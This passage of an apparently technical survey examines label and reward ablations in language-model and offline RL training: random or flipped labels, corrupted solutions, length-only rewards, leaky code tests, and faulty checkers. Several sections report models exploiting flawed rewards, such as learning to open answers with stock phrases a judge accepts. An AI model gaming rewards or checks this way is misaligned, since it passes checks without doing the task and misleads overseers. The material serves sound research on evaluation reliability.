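|---|---|---|
| Labels of the examples in a prompt | Example texts, possible labels, layout | The model could do the task without those labels |
| Answers or steps in worked solutions | The rest of each solution | Training helps even when the solutions are partly wrong |
| Which of two answers people preferred | Both answers | Training helps despite errors in the choices |
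| The question or other context, by hiding it | Correct labels | The benchmark's data gives answers away |
| Labels used to train a probe | The model under study | The probe can memorise arbitrary labels |

### Examples in a prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the examples' labels matter. They put 16 examples in each prompt, drew the labels at random from the possible ones, and tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

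Random labels are often right by chance, half the time if there are only two options. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement it had gained from correctly labeled examples. On classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10%, though it still did better than with no examples.

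Other parts of the examples often mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text and answers to expect in tasks the models could already do.

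In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that positive film reviews were labelled negative and negative ones positive. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score meant the model had followed the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the reversed labels perfectly. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and small models hardly changed their answers.

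These findings are compatible because a model can do well with random labels by relying on its earlier training, yet still follow reversed labels that contradict that training. CQL similarly did well on half-cheetah recordings with zero rewards but badly with negated ones. Wei and colleagues also found that further training on instructions made models follow reversed labels less. With reversed labels, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained version never scored below chance.

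Both papers studied models that are now several generations old. Later work supports the view that labels in a prompt matter, though models vary in how readily they follow reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversing the labels usually made LLaMa and Falcon models significantly less accurate if they had done better than chance with correct labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could learn reversed labels for financial news but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona.

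The evidence on small models is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters, including some with an architecture other than the standard transformer, improved at reversed tasks as the number of examples grew. The two results may be compatible, because a model can improve at a reversed task while still giving the reversed label less than half the time.

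*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on a task where they had to answer "no" when "yes" was correct and "yes" when "no" was correct. Prompting with examples alone did very badly, and fine-tuning on them did significantly better. A prompt ablation is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would respond to the same labels in training.

### Worked solutions

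In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The experimenter can corrupt the final answers, the steps or the order of the steps. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests all three on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The training set was 4,618 long solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the average also covers AMC and OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark.

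| Solutions used for training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits randomised | 87.6 | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
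| All reasoning steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |

The model trained on wrong answers scored 3.2 points lower on average than the one trained on correct answers, which is a third of the 9.6 points that training on correct answers added. Most of that gap comes from AIME, where the difference is three problems out of 30. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have far more questions, training on wrong answers produced roughly four-fifths of the gain from correct ones.

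Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters more than the content of its steps. The results with shuffled and deleted steps support this. Deleting the reasoning left a correct final explanation in every training example, yet the model did worse than before training. But content still matters, because randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The wrong-answer condition has the same two weaknesses as the incorrect-answer reward in RLVR: the steps may be mostly correct, and the questions are probably harder.

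Other studies found similar effects with different teachers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on failed solutions from a smaller model. As in the RLVR experiments, part of this gain may be recovery from a poor starting score. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 50.3% when trained on failed solutions and 53.5% when trained on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that solutions from a stronger model can be better training data than human-written ones, even when the model's final answers are wrong.

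Training on wrong answers does hurt performance on some tasks, however. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions. The model did significantly worse when trained only on reasoning that led to wrong answers than when trained only on reasoning that led to correct ones. One possible reason is that a failed mathematical solution still contains many useful steps, whereas a wrong answer about a short passage often comes from misreading it.

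### Flipped preferences

Many developers train models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each pair, it computes

margin = β × [log(current / starting probability of preferred answer) − log(current / starting probability of rejected answer)]

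and minimises

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

where β is a fixed setting. Flipping a label swaps the two answers, which reverses the sign of the margin. Both answers stay in the data.

Suppose a fraction p of the labels is flipped at random and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. The average loss is then lowest when the margin in favour of the better answer is ln((1 − p) / p). This is about 2.2 when 10% of the labels are flipped, 0.4 when 40% are and zero when half are. Random flips weaken the preference for better answers but shouldn't reverse it until more than half the labels are wrong.

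Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found much the same in practice. They trained a small model to summarise posts and hold conversations, and used a larger reward model to determine the correct labels and judge the results. The trained model still beat the starting model in more than half of comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but in less than half when the labels were random. The formula gives a margin of zero for random labels, which would leave the model where it started. However, a model trained with only one label per pair can also fit the random label each pair happened to get.

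When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Beyond 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A test at a single flip rate could therefore make the labels seem either unimportant or essential, depending on the rate.

More recent experiments also find that much of the benefit can remain after many labels are flipped, but the size of the loss varies. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels in a set of dialogues lowered DPO's win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the same flip rate lowered DPO's win rate over the starting model from 72–85% to 55–70%, depending on the setting. Dr. DPO, a variant designed for unreliable labels, lost less. How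 much the results depend on the labels is therefore partly due to the algorithm, as it was with recorded robot data.

Gao and colleagues put the error rate of the original labels in such datasets at 20 to 40% in many cases. If a quarter of the labels are originally wrong, flipping a random 40% of all labels leaves 45% wrong. The "clean" run, which is trained on the original labels, is therefore a weaker reference than a simulator run trained on the true reward.

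Win rates also depend on the opponent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on flipped labels with a DPO model trained on the original ones. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. A 34.5% win rate against this stronger opponent does not mean that training made the model worse than it was at the start. The paper's own method won between 53% and 55%, with its best result at the highest flip rate. Part of that advantage may come from the method being better in general, and training with it on the original labels would test this.

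Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), DPO's accuracy at judging pairs was 63.3% after training on the original labels and 62.3% when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Flipping 10% based on answer length reduced it to 51.7%, close to guessing. Gao and colleagues had found little difference between types of error, but none of their three types was tied to a surface feature such as length. An ablation that uses only random flips may therefore underestimate the harm from realistic mistakes. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that flips also weaken training on safety preferences.

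A simple rule can sometimes replace the judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always preferred the larger model's answer. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time. Training on the rule's labels worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's, except on one benchmark. The result shows that a detailed judgement of each pair was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that preferences were unnecessary, because the rule still carries information about quality.

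### Rewarding length alone

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to earn a high score from it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model's score with a measure of length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With a target of 120 tokens, an answer of that length gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 60 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows how often each model beat the starting model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. WebGPT contains general questions, Stack contains technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations.

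| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – (100) | – (203) | – (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only, no penalty for drift | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting-model answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 test questions, the differences of 1 or 2 points are too small to mean much. By the ablation's logic, the win rate is no evidence that training with the reward model taught anything beyond length.

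The judges in this experiment were language models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour long answers. That bias can't fully explain the length-only model's wins. On WebGPT, it wrote much shorter answers than the model trained with the learned reward and won nearly as often. On two of the datasets, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave longer text than length-only training, but fewer wins.

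The penalty for drifting away from the starting model seems to account for much of the rest. Without it, the length-only model's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The penalty acts like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where staying close to good data can make up for a poor reward.

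### Hiding part of the question

Another kind of test keeps the labels and removes part of the input. Researchers first used it widely on natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not be enough to answer reliably.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. On SNLI, a large and widely used dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Crowd workers had written the second sentences to fit assigned labels and had taken shortcuts, such as using negation to create a contradiction. Asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was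 "not taking money for any of her sticks". Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore pointed to a contradiction.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it reached 86.6%, while the best published result from systems that used both sentences was 80.6%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still includes the method as a baseline.

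The classifier's success shows that the benchmark's data contains clues that make the intended skill unnecessary. Unlike reward replacement, this test can't show whether an objective was necessary, because the classifier trains on correct labels. Its result would be the same whatever objective someone later used to train another model.

It also doesn't prove that a model with the full input uses those clues. Gururangan and colleagues found that a leading model scored 93.4% on the questions their classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, and inferred that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the questions without clues may also be harder. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly by editing the first sentence so that the correct label changed. The full-input models took the edits into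 account despite strong clues in the second sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

Language models can also answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the answer choices from three datasets. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this, and the models could sometimes infer the question from the choices. Inferring the question takes some skill, so a high score obtained this way is less clearly a fault than one obtained from a clue such as the word "never".

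Subtracting the choices-only score from the full score is misleading because a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there, as *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) points out. In that paper, the ranking of models changed little when the test was rewritten to penalise models that ignored the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models also beat chance without the question, but that training them to reason improved their scores more with the question than without it.

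### Random labels for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a language model's internal activity. High accuracy could mean that the model represents the property, or that the probe learned the task from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities with random labels. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They then defined

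selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

Each word always gets the same tag, so a probe can learn the tags by memorising words. If the tag were chosen at random for each occurrence, it would be impossible to learn, and the test would not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
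| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing layers. Probes on the first layer of ELMo, the language model studied, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have done better only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

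*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control task doesn't isolate the probe's own ability to learn. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The model's internal activity identifies each word, which makes the tags easier to memorise. Low selectivity could therefore come from the probe or from the model's internal activity.

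Shuffling labels can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels, which means they had learned something beyond position.

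Mao and colleagues present random-reward training as another answer to the problem that Hewitt and Liang raised. Unlike a probe, however, random-reward training changes the model's weights, so a gain may not reflect anything the model already represented.

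## Deciding what a result shows

A full ablation produces six scores, one each for the true, zero, random and negated rewards, one for imitation, and one for the base model. Offline agents rarely have a useful base model, and language models trained by RLVR have no recordings to imitate, so most experiments produce five. The table lists common patterns. Two scores count as close if they differ by less than a margin the experimenter chose before training.

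| Pattern | What it supports | What it does not show | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and all wrong rewards are close, and all beat imitation or the base model | The score did not need the reward labels | The algorithm cannot use labels | Use data on which wrong rewards fail |
| True, zero and random are close, but negated is far lower | The score did not need the labels, though the algorithm responds to them | The labels had no influence on the true-reward agent | Reward a different task on the same data |
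| True is far higher, and wrong rewards stay near imitation or the base model | The improvement depended on the labels | The system learned the intended skill | Reward answer format alone, and test on new questions |
| Wrong rewards score between the true reward and imitation or the base model | The labels added something, and so did something else | What percentage came from each | Vary the data or starting model as well as the labels |
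| True stays near the base model, and wrong rewards fall below it | The wrong rewards did damage | The true reward taught the model anything | Count how often the true reward paid out |
| All scores are close and high, including imitation | Copying the data is enough | The algorithm is good at maximising reward | Use recordings of worse behaviour |
| All scores are close and low | Very little, since training may have failed | The labels were unnecessary | Find a setting where the true reward helps |
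| Random beats zero | Random rewards affect training in some way that zeros do not | Random rewards contain task information | Offline, try random rewards that average zero; in RLVR, try better prompts |
| A wrong reward beats the true one | Something held back the true-reward run | The wrong reward describes the task better | Match deleted records and settings, then compare behaviour |

### Necessary and sufficient rewards

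If a wrong reward gives the same score as the true one, the true reward was not necessary for that score. It may still have been sufficient to produce the score without help from the data, and the agent trained on the true reward may have relied on it heavily. Li and colleagues' theorem allows for this, as a simplified table shows.

| | Data biased towards good behaviour | Data without that bias |
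|---|---|---|
| True reward | High score | High score |
| Wrong reward | High score | Low score |

An ablation on one biased dataset compares only the two scores in the first column. The experimenter also needs the scores in the second column to find out whether the reward alone can produce the result.

Equal scores can also come from different behaviour. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code much more often after training on rewards decided by coin toss than after training on correct rewards, so even if the two versions had scored the same on MATH-500, their scores might have differed on another benchmark. A direct way to test whether an algorithm uses its labels is to train for a different objective on the same data. Shin, Dragan and Brown did this when they trained agents to spin a pole in opposite directions.

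### Why 74% is not the data's share

*Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The first gain is about 74% of the second, but this does not by itself show that the data produced 74% of the gain and the reward the other 26%.

That conclusion assumes that the two contributions add up, but they can overlap. Suppose that a habit such as reasoning in code can correct 40 wrong answers and training on correct rewards can correct 50, but 30 of these are the same. With both, the model corrects 60. The habit alone would achieve 67% of those corrections and the correct rewards alone 83%, which adds up to 150%. The correct rewards add 20 corrections in a model that has the habit and 50 in a model that doesn't. The Qwen experiment measured only their contribution in a model that already had the habit, where correct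 rewards beat coin tosses by 7.7 points.

The data may not account for all of the gain that remains with random rewards, since the prompt, the answer format and the training algorithm may also contribute. The ratio of the two gains also depends on when and how they are measured. The 74% is the ratio after 300 steps, with both gains measured from the same starting score. After 150 steps, it was 15.6 / 28.8, or 54%. If the starting point is instead the untrained model's score without the chat template, random rewards produced a slight loss, so the ratio has no sensible interpretation. In any case, comparing the sizes of the gains doesn't establish what caused either one.

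### Seeds, questions and best runs

Scores vary with the random seed and the choice of test questions. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited runs or questions would give. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error from a single attempt at each of 500 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points; with 30 questions, it is about 8. More attempts at the same questions remove only part of this error, because the questions may be unusually easy or hard. When comparing two models, testing both on the same questions helps more, since a hard set lowers both scores.

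Comparing the best wrong-reward run with the average true-reward run favours the wrong reward, and the advantage grows with the number of wrong-reward runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of ten runs is on average about 6 points above the mean.

Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* introduces LiRE, a method that learns a reward from ranked recordings. On sweep, a robot-arm task, the last five policies from each LiRE run averaged a 77.5% success rate, compared with 94.1% for an older method. LiRE's best policy was competitive, so reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden most of the shortfall.

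### Testing whether two rewards are equivalent

A significance test checks whether a difference is too large to be explained by chance. If it isn't, the two rewards may be equally good, or the experiment may have had too few runs to tell them apart. With three runs per reward and a standard deviation of 4 points, most experiments would miss a real difference of 6 points.

In an equivalence test, the experimenter starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin in either direction. The experimenter rejects this assumption if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

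Suppose, for illustration, that the true reward averages 76.0 and zeros average 74.8. The standard deviation between seeds is 4.0 for both, and the margin is 3 points. With n runs per reward, the standard error of the difference is

√(4²/n + 4²/n)

For ten runs this is 1.79. The interval extends 1.73 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it is 1.2 ± 3.1.

| Runs per reward | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
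|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.53 | −3.5 to 5.9 | No | No |
| 10 | 1.79 | −1.9 to 4.3 | No | No |
| 40 | 0.89 | −0.3 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 160 | 0.45 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

Five or ten runs are too few for the experiment to show either a difference or equivalence. With 160 runs, it shows both, because the difference is real but smaller than the equivalence margin.

The margin must also be small compared with the improvement from training on the true reward. If that training beats imitation by only 3 points, a margin of 3 could make a reward that produces no improvement count as equivalent.

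### A preregistered test of a leaky reward

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the rules for judging them, including the margin, before seeing the results. The experiment compared a faulty reward with a stricter one rather than replacing a reward completely.

MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of a task's tests, so training on those tests rewards them every time they appear. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 of these tasks. One arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The arms differed only in the tests, and each used five seeds and 400 GRPO steps.

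Zhang then gave both sets of models 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from another programming benchmark, HumanEval+, and marked all the answers with the stricter kind of test. Zhang used a non-inferiority test, which checks the difference in one direction only, to see whether the leaky reward made the model worse by 1.5 points or more. Each set's score came from 11,680 answers, but Zhang treated each seed as one observation because answers from the same trained model are not independent.

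The models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The one-sided upper limit on the leaky reward's disadvantage was 0.75 points, half the margin, so the leaky reward passed. Zhang describes this as a bound on the effect, not evidence that it is zero, and says the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* overstates the result when it describes held-out accuracy as "unaffected".

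The margin was wide for such a small model. Training improved both arms by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. Training with a leaky reward could have lost nearly three-quarters of that gain and stayed within the margin. The measured upper limit of 0.75 points is more reassuring, but it still allows a loss of more than a third of the gain.

The leak had a much larger effect on the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Someone who judged the two runs by their training rewards would have picked the leaky run. Zhang had predicted where the leak would be by sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model. On the tasks flagged by this audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

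A program that failed the stricter tests was not always wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 recorded cases and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that the stricter tests rejected, invalid test inputs and programs that hit a resource limit. The two rewards therefore differed less in real accuracy than the raw failure counts suggest, which may be one reason the final scores were so close.

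An average can also hide harm to particular tasks, but the evidence for such harm here is weak. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with leaky tests, the stricter reward beat the leaky one by 1.6 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap. In a repeat with a DeepSeek coding model, the leaky reward did better on such tasks by about 1.4 points.

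Zhang also trained the DeepSeek model and a small Llama model for 800 steps to see whether they would exploit the leak more over time. Neither showed a detectable increase, but the evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek, because the Llama experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. All three models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models that are better at finding faults in their tests.

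### How much error training tolerates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe an unreliable checker with two numbers. The false-positive rate a is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate b is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

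GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the leading term, a. The remaining factor, 1 − a − b, measures how much of the true signal is left. This factor puts the replacement rewards used in ablations on the same scale as ordinary checking errors.

| Checker | a | b | Surviving signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
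| Rejects everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Rewards that are right more often than wrong still favor correct answers on average, which explains why Qwen2.5-7B could learn when 40% of questions had flipped verdicts but not when half did. Learning despite 40% errors is therefore not evidence that a model ignores its rewards.

The outcome depends on the type of error as well as the surviving signal. *Checking the Checkers* reports experiments on code generation in which the signal was 0.3. Models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when trained without errors.

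| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random reversal of every verdict in up to 15% of groups | Best validation reward within 2 points of error-free training |
| Random reversal of 10% of individual verdicts | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| A rule that rejects some correct answers | Score of 51.8 instead of 54.5 |
| The model's own wrong answers used as the answer key | Loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong and 9.8 at 100% |
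| Acceptance of any answer that begins with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a sound check |
| A language-model judge that accepts stock opening phrases | 94% of outputs become "Thought Process:" |

The rows come from different models and benchmarks, so only large differences between them are informative. The first two rows are surprising because reversing 10% of verdicts leaves more signal (0.8) than reversing 15% of groups (0.7). This may be partly because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. If all eight answers are correct, reversing every verdict leaves their rewards equal and causes no update. Reversing only one verdict gives that correct answer an advantage of about −2.6, so the model learns to avoid it.

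Random errors partly cancel over many answers, but an error that always rewards the same feature does not. The damage depends on how often the model already produces the feature and how much extra reward it brings. If the model never triggers the error, it can't learn from it. In the experiments behind the "Certainly" result, a model did not learn to exploit a feature that the checker accepted only half the time.

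MBPP's leaky tests accept the same wrong programs every time, yet they did little measurable damage. Zhang found that the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and that training did not make them more common. When correct and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so GRPO did not reinforce the wrong ones more strongly. The whole positive advantage went to programs that failed the stricter tests only when every passing program in a group failed them, which happened in about 12% of the groups in which any program passed.

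Checker errors that depend on an answer's format can be much worse than their average rate suggests. Cai and colleagues tested a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. Subtracting both error rates from 1 leaves a positive signal for each group, 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for riskier ones. Yet training with this checker lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

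A correction based on the error rates raised the average to 31.2%. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, it changes a reward of 1 to (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 to −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14, so a correct answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the update. The corrected and uncorrected runs therefore also differ in whether rewards are normalised, and some of the improvement may come from that difference.

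The model and the training settings also affect tolerance of label errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments without clipping in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. An experimenter who wants to know how much a system depends on its labels should therefore test several error rates and at least one systematic error, using the settings intended for the final run.

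### Screening a dataset before using it

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* applies a screen like Shin, Dragan and Brown's to 11 Meta-World datasets and three of simulated walking and hopping. Eight of the Meta-World datasets contain everything an agent did while learning a task, until it succeeded about half the time. The researchers trained IQL on each with the true reward and with zero, random and negated rewards. The table gives success rates averaged over six seeds and the last five policies of each run.

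| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 98.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Lever-pull | 98.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Dial-turn | 75.4% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| Drawer-open | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% |

On the first three tasks, wrong rewards almost never led to success. On the last two, an agent trained with every reward set to zero succeeded about a quarter of the time, but the true reward still made a large difference. This is probably because the recordings include so many of the learning agent's failures that staying close to them doesn't favour success.

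A dataset can pass this screen and still be a poor way to rank methods. On drawer-open, a standard method that learned its reward from 500 comparisons succeeded 98.1% of the time, so a better method could score only slightly higher. The screen also used only IQL, which had been unusually sensitive to negated rewards on Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings. Designers should therefore repeat the screen with a more pessimistic algorithm, such as ATAC, before they use these datasets to compare such algorithms.

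Training on the true reward doesn't always give the best results. On a task where a robot arm has to reach over a wall to press a button, agents succeeded 56.3% of the time with the true reward and 79.1% with a reward LiRE learned from 500 comparisons. Comparing agents trained on true and wrong rewards can therefore understate how much a well-designed reward could contribute.

### What to report

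*Checking the Checkers* proposes a reporting protocol for RLVR studies. The list below adapts parts of it to reward-label ablations and adds the statistical details readers need to judge a small gap.

- The margin, number of seeds and main comparisons, with the date on which the experimenter fixed them.
- Scores for the true, zero, random and negated rewards, and for imitation or a well-prompted base model.
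- The score of every run, the average with its interval, and the final checkpoint as well as the best one.
- Any other difference between runs, such as deleted records, filtered questions or separately tuned settings.
- How often the true reward paid out during training, with a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the training reward.
- The checker's version and settings, and its false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.
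- Results for more than one algorithm or model family and, for language models, on questions written after the model's training data was collected.
- The answers and verdicts themselves, so that others can mark them again.

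## What the test can and cannot tell a safety evaluation

A safety score counts events such as collisions or harmful answers. Like any other benchmark score, it can reflect the stated objective or biases in the training data. An evaluator needs to know which, because good behaviour that depends on the data may disappear in situations the data did not contain.

### Safe navigation without a safety objective

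Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A simple point robot or a car must press buttons, drive in circles, reach goals or push objects, at two levels of difficulty. Every recorded step has a task reward and a separate safety cost. The researchers deleted every step with a nonzero cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining steps with the ordinary task reward. Neither algorithm received the safety costs or the limit on acceptable cost.

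The comparison uses the best published result on each dataset from algorithms designed for safety, which were trained on the full data and given the limit on total cost. The published results are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. Dividing a cost by each limit and averaging the results is the same as dividing it by 34.29, so an agent counts as safe if its total cost is at most 34.29, which is a normalised cost of 1.

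| Task (four datasets each) | Safe: ATAC | Safe: PSPI | Safe: best specialised method | ATAC's cost | Best specialised method's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.82–1.25 | 1.35–1.60 |
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.79–5.96 | 0.69–2.53 |
| Goal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.94–2.30 | 0.78–1.31 |
| Push | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.51–0.96 | 0.40–1.07 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 7 | | |

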